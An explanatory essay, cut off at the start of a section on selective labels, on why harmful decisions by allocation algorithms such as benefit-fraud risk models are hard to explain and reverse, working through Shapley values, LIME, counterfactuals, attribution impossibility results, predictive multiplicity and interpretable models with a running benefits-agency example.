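# Why Harmful Decisions by Self-Learning Allocation Algorithms Are Hard to Explain and Reverse

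## What these systems do and what correcting a decision involves

An allocation algorithm is a procedure for distributing something scarce among people, such as money, medical care, housing or donor organs, or a burden, such as a fraud investigation. Governments, insurers, hospitals, lenders and employers use them. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model between 2013 and 2020 to select benefit applications for staff to check by hand. Some allocation algorithms are rules that officials wrote and programmers turned into software. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer fits a statistical model to past cases and the organisation applies that model to new people.

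Any of these procedures can treat someone wrongly. That person usually wants to know why, to have the decision changed and to recover what they lost because of it. How far this is possible depends on the type of system and on the meaning of "explain" and "correct", since each word covers several different things.

### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications in a month. It trains a model on older applications that its inspectors have already checked. Each older application has a set of features, which are recorded facts such as income, household size and employer, and the inspector's verdict on whether it contained an error. A training program adjusts the model until it predicts the verdicts from the features as well as it can. The model then gives each new application a risk score, a number the agency can use to rank applications or compare with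 a threshold.

The agency wants to know which applications contain errors, but its data record only the errors that an inspector found and wrote down. A measurable stand-in like this is usually called a proxy target. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of police forces that predict arrests because nobody can observe all crime.

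Of the 10,000 new applications, 500 contain errors, and nobody knows which. The agency has enough inspectors for 200 checks, so it selects the 200 applications with the highest scores and withholds payment until an inspector has checked them. (An agency with more staff might instead check every application above a fixed score.) The inspectors ask for payslips, read them, and decide whether to make, reduce or refuse each payment. They find errors in 100 of the 200 applications.

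The model did far better than chance. One application in twenty has an error, so 200 random checks would have found about ten errors, while the model's 200 checks found 100. But 100 people whose applications were in order had to wait for their money, and 400 of the 500 errors were missed. Even a perfect ranking would have missed 300, because inspectors could check only 200 applications.

If the agency runs a self-learning system, it then adds the new verdicts to its data and refits the model. It has verdicts on 200 applications and none on the other 9,800, a gap researchers call selective labels. The refitted model will pick the next month's checks, and those checks will supply the data for the following refit, which creates a feedback loop.

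### In what sense the 100 delays were wrong

It would be natural to say that the system made 100 mistakes. Whether that is right depends on a distinction that Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, draw with some care. Applied to the agency, it goes like this. Each applicant has a property $y$ that the agency cannot see: $y = 1$ if the application contains an error and $y = 0$ if it does not. Ideally the agency would check exactly those with $y = 1$. Since it cannot, it looks at the features $x$, and at the probability $p(x)$ that an application with those features contains an error, and checks when $p(x)$ exceeds some threshold $\tau$. But it does not know $p$ either. It has only the trained model's estimate $\hat{p}$, which it applies to the data on file, $\tilde{x}$, and those data may themselves be wrong. So the rule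 it actually follows is to check when

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau.$$

In the paper's terminology, a decision is "normatively incorrect" when it does not match $y$, and "epistemically incorrect" when it does not match the decision that the true probability, given the person's true features, would warrant.

If each of the 200 applications really did have a 50% chance of containing an error, about 100 blameless people would be delayed without any malfunction. Each delay would follow the agency's rule but go against its aim. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an ethical one because whoever sets it decides how many such delays to accept. But if an applicant's file contains a stranger's second job, the agency has departed from its own rule, and the applicant can prove it with a payslip.

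The threshold formula leaves out the effect of the capacity limit. Whether an application is in the top 200 depends on the scores of the other 9,999. Someone could have the same score in March and April but face a check only in April, because fewer other applications scored higher that month. Even a full explanation of the person's score would therefore not explain why they were checked.

### Systems that learn and systems that do not

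The organisation behind a self-learning system refits its model from time to time on new cases, often ones the system selected. A trained-once system is also fitted to past data, but its model then stays the same. In a fixed-rule system, people set the rules or weights, and new cases don't change them. The invented agency's first month would look the same under a self-learning system as under a trained-once system, because the two differ only from the first refit onward.

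Public debate often does not distinguish between these systems because their decision letters look the same, they are all called algorithms, and many of the same complaints apply to them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three forms of automation: putting hand-written rules into software, training a model to imitate past human decisions, and training a model to predict some outcome. They point out that many of the troubles people blame on machine learning come from the hand-written kind. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years based on faulty Post Office software, which was not an allocation algorithm and did not learn from data. In Arkansas, a rule-based system for allocating home care had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for one person because that person was an amputee.

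In practice, a model that predicts outcomes may also be imitating people. The agency's model is supposed to predict errors, but an "error" in its data is whatever an inspector judged to be one, so the model is partly learning to imitate the inspectors' judgments. Barocas and colleagues suspect that many models with a seemingly objective target are like this.

Scandals involving fixed-rule systems show that institutions can fail to correct a system even when a programmer could read its rules in an afternoon. Because those systems did not learn, the failures cannot be blamed on learning.

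### Four sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people it affects, the staff who use it or its makers cannot tell why it gave a certain output. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* identified three sources of opacity, and later writers have largely kept that division.

One source of opacity Burrell identifies is secrecy. When Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin after a 2013 arrest, the judge justified a six-year prison term partly by citing a high-risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, recounts that neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the score was calculated, because the program's maker, Equivant, treats the algorithm as a trade secret. Such secrecy also keeps defendants from finding out whether the company ever refits its model. Another source is lack of technical skill, since few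 people can read the code even when it is public. Burrell's remaining source is the mathematics itself. A model can combine hundreds of features so that the effect of each depends on the values of the rest, and then no short list of reasons matches the calculation. The calculation itself can always be recited, but that may not help the person affected. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a rejected job applicant who learns that the application activated node 64879508 of a network, which may be true but is useless to the applicant.

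Different sources of opacity call for different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose its formula, and an expert can read complicated code. Neither disclosure nor expert reading is enough for the mathematical kind, which Chesterman calls natural opacity. The options there are to develop new forms of explanation, accept that some decisions will go unexplained, or keep machines from making such decisions.

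In self-learning systems, missing records of past model versions add another source of opacity to Burrell's three. Suppose the agency scores an application in March, refits its model in April and hears the appeal in June. Unless someone archived the March model, the data on file when the application was scored and the cut-off for that month's 200 checks, the agency cannot explain the decision, even under a court order.

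The agency often could not recreate the March model by training it again on the March data. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that starts off the computer's random draws), and different seeds give different models. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that models from the same process, with almost identical accuracy, can give the same person opposite decisions, which is known as predictive multiplicity. A reconstruction may therefore perform just as well as the lost model across all 10,000 applications and still produce a different decision on the one under appeal. The agency has a much better chance of recreating the model if it has kept the exact code, data, settings and seed.

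### Explanation, recourse and contestation

People who ask for an explanation of a decision may want to know what caused it or what reasons count in its favour. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, calls the first kind of explanation causal and the second normative. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach could explain accurately how the team was picked without giving any reason that justifies the choice.

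For complex models, the causal explanation is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. A common type is the counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. For example, the agency might tell an applicant that the payment would have gone through without a check if they had one fewer change of address in the past year.

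The applicant's options depend on whether the decision was right. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. This assumes the first decision was correct. Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong to have it overturned. For example, an applicant who moved house three times can seek recourse by staying put. Advice to move less often won't help an applicant who never moved but whose file includes a namesake's addresses, so that applicant needs to contest the decision.

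Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The data on file may be wrong in a way that changed the outcome. There may be relevant facts that the model has no field for, such as the dated drafts a student uses to answer a charge of cheating. Or equally good models may give different results for the same person, which suggests that the outcome depended on something like the random seed. In all three cases, the organisation holds most of the evidence, or at least the means of testing it.

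### Why reasons matter to the person affected

The autonomy argument for explanation is that people need some idea of what counts in decisions that will shape their lives. Without it, they cannot prepare by choosing courses, building up a credit history or collecting references. Vaassen tests this with an imaginary system, GOV-1, that selects candidates for every government job. It is more reliable than any human panel, applicants can demand a second review, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody can tell how it weighs applicants' questionnaire answers, so a student who wants a government career cannot know whether to study for higher grades or go on an exchange programme. According to the autonomy argument, this opacity is wrong even when every decision is accurate, because it hides how people could have influenced their own prospects.

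Retraining makes this worse, because planning takes years and an explanation of this year's model may be out of date once the model is retrained. The GOV-1 case does not show this problem.

Vredenburgh adds the backward-looking half, self-defence. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. never learns the charge, so he could not have avoided the offence and cannot answer the accusation. Vredenburgh's real case is a scheme in Washington, D.C., that scored teachers with a proprietary statistical model. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. The model is not known to have learned from the dismissals it led to. The two halves support each other, since it makes little sense to plan around rules if people cannot get misapplications corrected.

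A well-known objection is that human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions have serious transparency problems, and worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. Some researchers go further and say that algorithms are easier to correct than people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states the core of the objection as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

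The second premise looks like the weak one. If an unexplained decision harms someone's ability to plan or defend themselves, it does so whoever made it, and both Vaassen and Vredenburgh accept that their arguments also apply to human institutions. Barocas and colleagues also dispute the comparison, because bureaucracies rather than lone individuals have long handled hiring, credit and benefits, and bureaucracies have files, stated criteria and appeals. They cite the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's view that institutions require officials to give reasons precisely because human minds are inscrutable and prone to error. The objection is still relevant to the type of explanation people should get. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations that resemble the reasons people give one another, rather than accounts of a system's internal architecture.

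Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that for most decisions an explanation is unnecessary, unobtainable or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right to explanation, though how rare they are is at least partly an empirical question.

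### Four things "correction" can mean

Suppose 30 of the agency's 100 needless delays had the same cause. A payroll company changed its file format, and the agency's import program began counting some salaries twice. One of the 30 people affected complains.

The agency can change that one decision. An inspector looks at the payslip and releases the money without needing to learn anything about the payroll file, and the other 29 keep waiting. Appeal statistics count this kind of correction in the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change in the appellant's favour.

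Or the agency can change the model, in this case by repairing the import and refitting. This protects next month's applicants but doesn't help people who applied last month. Inspectors will still check 200 applications, so the change also moves other people up the list.

Finding everyone else affected is a separate job. Most of the 30 may never complain, and some may not know a score existed. The agency would have to search its records for salaries it counted twice, then use both the old model and the old data to work out whose ranking this changed. An outside group might find these people through an audit, a systematic test of a system's outputs, data or code across many cases. The search is harder if the agency has already repaired the model and kept no copy of the old version.

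Redress means restoring or compensating people for past wrong decisions. Making a late payment is the easy part, but the applicant may have borrowed at high interest in the meantime, or missed rent and lost a flat. Other offices may have copied the fraud flag into their own files. In a self-learning system, a wrong decision can also affect the training data. If an inspector trusted the doubled salary and recorded an error, that verdict counts as a confirmed case at the next refit. It will still count after a successful appeal unless someone tells the people who maintain the model.

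## What explanation methods can show about a single decision

Suppose the benefits agency hires more inspectors and starts checking every application with a score of 0.6 or more. For one small benefit, its model uses only two facts. $A$ is 1 if the applicant had more than one employer in the past year, and $B$ is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode district. Otherwise they are 0. The score is

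$$f(A,B) = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.2AB.$$

An applicant who has two employers and lives in the district scores 0.8, so the agency withholds the payment until an inspector checks the file. The applicant asks why the agency is withholding it.

With a model this small, the agency could send the formula. Real models often have dozens or hundreds of features, so an agency would use a post-hoc method such as Shapley values, LIME or a counterfactual explanation. Running these methods on the small formula is still useful because we can compare their output with what the model actually does.

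### The same score explained three ways

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide what a group earns among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee later adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. The method starts from a baseline, here a person with $A = B = 0$ and a score of 0.2, and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time. A feature's contribution is the jump in the score when its turn comes. Since the jump can depend on the order, the method averages over all orders. For $p$ features, the value of feature $j$ is

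$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. (SHAP usually averages over the training data instead of using one baseline person.)

If $A$ goes first, it adds 0.3, and $B$ then adds 0.3. If $B$ goes first, it adds 0.1, and $A$ then adds 0.5. On average $A$ gets 0.4 and $B$ gets 0.2, which add up to 0.6, the gap between 0.2 and 0.8.

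Without the second employer the score would have been 0.3, and with a different postcode it would have been 0.5, so either change alone would have avoided the check. But an applicant who reads the shares will probably conclude that the second employer was the main problem and the postcode a minor one. Subtracting the postcode's share from the score even wrongly predicts a check, since 0.8 minus 0.2 is 0.6, which is still high enough for one. The shares are averages over the different orders in which factors can be added, so they don't show the applicant what one particular change would have done.

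LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It invents cases similar to the applicant's, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the applicant $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,[f(z) - g(z)]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $G$ is the class of simple models allowed, usually linear ones, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of the invented case $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, point out that mathematics alone cannot determine which weights, penalty or class of simple models to use.

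The choice affects the coefficients even in the example, which has only four possible cases. If all four count equally and there is no complexity penalty, LIME gives $A$ a coefficient of 0.4 and $B$ a coefficient of 0.2, the same as Shapley. If each difference from the applicant's data instead divides a case's weight by ten, the coefficients become 0.48 and 0.28, although both pairs are correct LIME outputs for the same person.

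A counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017, is the nearest input that gets a different decision:

$$x_c = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{d}(x') \neq \hat{d}(x),$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the decision that follows from the model. In the example there are two candidates, "one employer" and "another postcode", and which is nearer depends on how the distance measure compares a change of job with a change of address. Most software does not even look for the nearest input, Freiesleben and colleagues note, and returns a reasonably close one instead. Still, each of the two statements is true of the model, and each answers a question that the Shapley values left open. (It stays true only until the agency refits the model, so advice based on it can expire.)

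Suppose the second employer on an applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. All three methods give the same output as they would for someone who really has two jobs, because they use only the model and the data on file, and neither includes the payslip that would expose the mistake. The methods also cannot show whether an applicant who does have two jobs filled in the form correctly, which is what the agency wanted to learn. An explanation of the score would therefore not reveal a wrongful selection in either case.

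### How little an attribution can reveal about a model

The misleading postcode share might look like a quirk of one formula. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides up a model's output, as Shapley values do. The theorems cover every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over the baseline $\mu$:

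$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

The other property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties, which researchers have often treated as a mark of quality.

Imagine someone who sees only the attributions and has to say whether raising a feature a little would raise the score or lower it. Call the success rate on models where the score falls the sensitivity, and the success rate on models where it rises the specificity, each measured on the least favourable model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

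$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

So a person who can guarantee 80% success on one kind of model can guarantee at most 20% on the other. Tossing a coin guarantees 50% on both, which is at least as good on average.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is weekly working hours, the baseline is zero hours and the applicant works 30. Two models both give a score of 0.2 at zero hours and 0.7 at 30 hours, but at 30 hours the first model's score is still rising, while the second's peaked at 25 hours and is falling. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether working slightly shorter hours would have helped. The proof extends this idea to show that any attribution can occur with any model behaviour near the applicant, because one can change the model far from the applicant until the attributions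 add up as completeness requires.

The theorem applies only to model classes flexible enough to bend in this way, which include neural networks but not linear models, for which attributions work well. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions may be more reliable for ordinary trained models than for the ones in the proof. To examine this, Bilodeau and colleagues took a simple family of one-variable models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and proved that under mild conditions the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of them. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random seeds. They then used twenty test cases to check how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive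 to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments.

LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, the kind that benefit agencies and lenders mostly hold. On other tasks they failed too, and users cannot tell in advance whether they will work.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features also fails for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves that attribution to groups of features can succeed where this fails. In the agency's case, a grouped attribution could assign 0.3 to the second employer, 0.1 to the postcode and 0.2 to their combination, which reproduces the formula exactly. But with hundreds of features, the number of possible groups is enormous, and somebody has to choose which ones to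 report.

A cruder approach is to change a feature, run the model again and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if one repeats it often enough and the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to find out, with more than 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. An agency can easily do this with its own model on its own computer, but the applicant cannot, because they have no access to the model.

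### Explanations from the other side of a dispute

The discussion so far assumes that the agency is trying to explain its decision as well as it can. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, doubt that this assumption is safe. They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand the tool's errors, because both sides want a better tool. But an applicant who has been refused a loan may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has a reason to prefer explanations that give no grounds for a challenge.

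An agency can choose an explanation that suits it without lying. In the running example, it can truthfully write, "You would not have been selected if you had had only one employer," and not mention that a different postcode would have had the same effect. If the applicant asks for a fuller account, the agency can send the Shapley values, which make the postcode look secondary, or try several settings of LIME and send the result it likes best. With many features, there are far more explanations to choose from, and Bordt and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot detect how the provider chose among them. Researchers have shown repeatedly that explanations can conceal what a model relies on.

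According to Bordt and colleagues, an independent examiner who tests an explanation can at best establish that it is consistent with the decision, and every explanation in the previous paragraph would pass that test. An examiner with enough access to do more could test the decisions directly, which would make the explanation redundant. They conclude that anyone who uses a black-box model (one whose workings people cannot follow) has considerable discretion over how to explain its decisions. A society unwilling to grant that discretion has to forbid the use of such models for those decisions.

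A benefits office is probably more adversarial in some cases than in others. It has some interest in avoiding needless checks, because they waste its inspectors' time, and a single complaint about one file may do it little harm. It has more reason to resist a complaint that could discredit the whole model.

### An error somewhere nearby

The usual hope is that people can prove a decision was wrong by comparing an honest, accurate explanation of it with common sense. If the explanation shows the model doing something absurd, they would have grounds for a complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues trace this hope to the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas.

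Freiesleben and colleagues produced such an absurd result with a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree once, without limiting its depth, and searched for counterfactuals for the people it rejected. The tree rejected one applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same application for 1,382. LIME's explanation also showed a larger loan counting in this applicant's favour.

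It does not follow that this applicant should have got the loan, as an adapted version of one of the paper's counterexamples shows. Let $x$ be an applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the true probability of repayment is also $x$. The bank approves a loan when its model estimates a probability above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates $2x$ for incomes below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ for the rest, so the bank approves everyone with an income between 0.25 and 0.75.

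An applicant at 0.2 is rejected and learns that someone at 0.26, who is nearly identical, would have been approved. The mistake is to approve the second applicant, since the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26 and the bank should reject both. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME correctly reports that more income lowers the score, which makes no sense in lending. Yet the bank correctly approves this applicant and everyone nearby.

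Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a hierarchy. At the top they place decisions that are normatively or epistemically incorrect, in the senses that the agency's first month illustrated. They call these decisions normatively or epistemically contestable, even if the person cannot prove the error. Below these are two weaker conditions. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if some sufficiently similar set of data would get an epistemically wrong decision, and a model is "somewhere inaccurate" if it estimates some nearby probability wrongly. If the data on file are correct, an epistemically wrong decision implies a wrong decision somewhere nearby, which implies a wrong estimate somewhere nearby, but neither implication holds in reverse.

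They then prove that an applicant can reach only the lower two levels by pointing to a conflict between a sound intuition and an explanation. This holds for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for a short list of conditions sufficient to produce the decision in nearly all similar cases. The intuition may also be unsound. For example, a lender may have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even though they are very similar.

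The absurd explanation is still useful, because in this case the strange advice about the loan amount pointed to a model that nobody should use. The German credit tree was right for 68% of the people in the test data, while about 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks, so a bank that approved everybody would have done slightly better. The researchers meant this tree to be a bad model, and their shallow tree reached 73%. Knowing that the model is bad helps a developer or an auditor more than it helps the applicant, who may still be one of the bad risks.

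### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, listed in the first section: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts the model ignored. Some of these prove much more than others.

Suppose the agency trains its model 100 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and all 100 versions perform about equally well. For one applicant, 30 versions call for a check and 70 do not. If the true probability warrants a check, 70 versions are wrong about this applicant. If it does not, 30 are wrong. Either way at least 30% are wrong, and the agency picked its model from this pool without any reason to prefer it. In general,

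$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \;\geq\; \min\bigl\{P(\hat{d}=1),\; P(\hat{d}=0)\bigr\},$$

where the probabilities run over the arbitrary choices in training, and the data on file are assumed to be correct. This is a rare case in which an applicant could learn something about the correctness of a decision without knowing the truth. To keep the agency from selecting convenient versions, Freiesleben and colleagues want it to draw them at random and without regard to the person's data.

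The bound measures how unreliable the training procedure is for this applicant, but it does not identify which versions are right, so the 30 that call for a check could be correct. Agreement between versions is not reassuring either, because if all 100 learned from the same skewed verdicts, they may all be wrong while the bound is zero. There is also no obvious level of disagreement at which a decision should be reversed. A 50 to 50 split makes the decision look arbitrary, but a 3 to 97 split might not persuade anyone to reverse it.

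Wrong data are a simpler case. If the applicant proves that the second employer belongs to someone else, the agency can change $A$ from 1 to 0, run the model again and get 0.3. Under its own rule, the agency should not have selected this application, and it could object only by casting doubt on its own model. But the applicant has to know what is in the file and be able to show that the correction changes the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose that people should see the data used about them and have "what-if" access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

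An applicant who does have two jobs might have a letter from the tax office confirming that both salaries are correctly declared, but the model cannot take that letter into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of evidence overruling evidence. They support its use with a theorem showing that if the decision maker knows the true probabilities, considering extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

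As stated, that is true only when the threshold is one half. Suppose an agency checks everyone with a risk above 10%, and 100 applicants each have a 5% risk of an error. The agency checks nobody and misses about five errors, which makes five wrong decisions. Then new evidence shows that 25 of these people have a 20% risk and the other 75 have none. The agency checks the 25, finds all five errors and delays 20 people whose applications were in order, so it now makes 20 wrong decisions. This is still an improvement by the agency's own standards, because a 10% threshold implies that a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless check. If a needless check counts as one unit of harm, the total has fallen from 45 to 20. Extra evidence is therefore still worth hearing, but the gain may go to the agency, while the extra delays fall on applicants.

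The larger difficulty is practical, because no one has a trained model that can estimate how much a letter from the tax office should change the score. A person has to judge it instead. The burden also shifts to the applicant, who must now explain why the letter matters. Freiesleben and colleagues expect that this will often end in negotiation.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026) ask a similar question in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked, rather than as a property of the decision. They adopt a triggering standard of evidence, under which the information need only show a serious possibility of error for a review to begin. An overturn standard would require enough information to change the decision.

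This removes much of the apparent conflict with the "somewhere" theorems. The advice to borrow 38 more would not meet the standard for overturning a decision, but it could well meet the standard for triggering a review. However, if every strange explanation triggered a review, an agency would have a great many to conduct. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that most models have errors somewhere, so a strange explanation is a weak signal.

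The two papers disagree about discrimination, where Huang and Grote think a single counterfactual can be enough to establish a complaint. In their example, employers rejected Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. His complaint needs the statement "with a better test result, you would have got an interview", but he would also have to show that the result reflected the disorder and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. For some features, such as race, the counterfactual could be sufficient by itself, as in "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview".

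The theorems do not apply to this kind of objection because it concerns the grounds for the decision rather than its accuracy, and so does not depend on the true probability. If the benefits agency may not use postcodes, and a different postcode would have cleared the applicant, then the agency broke the rule in the applicant's own case, not just in similar ones. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical objections aside, so their result stands but covers only some of people's complaints.

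The argument does not cover cases where the model uses a forbidden feature indirectly. If the model has a field for postcode but none for race, changing the applicant's race changes nothing in the calculation, even in a city where postcode predicts race almost perfectly. Huang and Grote acknowledge that this kind of discrimination raises separate problems.

Finding the right counterfactual is also hard. It may not be the nearest one, which is why Huang and Grote insist that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual about an inadmissible feature. It is also unlikely to be the one an organisation offers as advice, since advice should concern things people can change, and people cannot easily change their race or age. A model's discrimination may show only when several features change together. For example, it might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only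 her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Ruling this out requires testing every combination of changes, and ten inadmissible features with two values each give 1,023 combinations.

For other kinds of error, Huang and Grote are about as pessimistic as Freiesleben and colleagues. In one of their invented cases, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the error, but the bank might send her a different one. It would be easier to show Aisha the record and ask whether it is right. In another case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model has picked up a real pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case leads to too much iron. The counterfactual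 "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would not be high" is useful to him only if he knows enough about nutrition and his own illness to see why the pattern does not apply. Even then, his case against the prediction rests on the diagnosis, which is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model several times with their own questions, helped by a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier disputes. This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want, and to the repeated runs that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend on mathematical grounds. It takes the choice of explanation away from the organisation, which partly addresses the worry about adversaries. But the number of questions must be limited, since with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private data about other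 people. People can also learn how to adjust their applications to get past the model, and Huang and Grote expect the already privileged to be best at this. They don't say how much of these risks is acceptable. Their analysis covers only fully automated decisions, so it fits the agency's selection for checks better than an inspector's later decision about the payment.

### Models that people can read

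An organisation could avoid relying on unreliable explanations by not using black-box models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that designers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. A person can follow the actual workings of an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted features, so nobody needs a second model to approximate it.

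Rudin disputes the standard objection that simple models are less accurate. She argues that with structured data and meaningful features, complex models often have no significant advantage. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the secret program behind Eric Loomis's risk score. Using data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS found a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also argues more generally that when many different models do equally well on a task, they are likely to include at least one that people can read.

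Babic and Cohen share her distrust of post-hoc methods. They stress that a method like LIME builds a second model to imitate the first, and that the imitation cannot be perfect, because a simple model that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. They illustrate this with an invented law school that admits students based on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test. A small neural network draws a curved line between the students it admits and those it rejects, and the explanation is a straight line that fits the curve around a typical LSAT score of 165. An applicant with a score of 175 who trusted the straight line would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires 3.4.

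In practice, LIME would draw a new line for this applicant. Babic and Cohen think that makes things worse, because two applicants who compare their letters may find that the rule in one contradicts the decision in the other. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and compare them to one given by a court clerk who does not know why a judge refused a prisoner parole. The clerk notices that everyone granted parole that morning had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that lacking one was the reason.

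The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that the true reason matters less than this suggests. On this view, a bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant a legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if the algorithm's decision did not depend on it. Babic and Cohen answer that people who plan around a reason need it to be the actual one. Raising a credit score will not help an applicant who was refused for something else. They concede that courts often accept reasons that merely justify a ruling, but say this is because judges may not know their own motives. An organisation that chooses an interpretable model can find out what determined its decision.

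They nevertheless do not call for a general legal duty to use interpretable models. Simple rules become unwieldy with thousands of inputs. The best interpretable model cannot outperform the best model of any kind, and in areas such as medical imaging it may be clearly worse. A general ban on complex models would also hold back innovation while it is still unclear which models work best for which tasks. They also oppose laws that demand post-hoc explanations, because these would only make decisions seem transparent. They support a presumption that an organisation should use an interpretable model unless it has evidence that an opaque one is more suitable. For allocating scarce organs and for criminal justice, they think it may be right to require interpretable models even if they are somewhat less accurate.

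Rudin's case looks strong for the decisions discussed here, which mostly rest on tabular data, and the burden of proof that Babic and Cohen propose seems reasonable. With a readable model, the applicant in the running example would not need Shapley values or LIME, because the formula itself shows that the postcode counts and that either change would have avoided the check. The agency would also have less room to choose a flattering explanation.

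However, a readable model would not reveal that the second employer belongs to someone else with the same name, and it could not take a letter from the tax office into account any more than a neural network could. Rudin argues that when many models are equally good, at least one is likely to be readable. But having many equally good models also produces predictive multiplicity, where the models disagree about the same person. An agency that picks the readable model may still be picking one of a hundred that disagree about the applicant, who can object to that choice as much as to any other.

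## Why a system trained on its own decisions can miss its errors

Even a lender with a perfectly readable model needs to check whether its decisions were right. It can record which approved applicants repay, but refused applicants have no loan to repay, so the lender cannot tell from its repayment data which refusals were wrong. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this gap selective labels in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge released that defendant.

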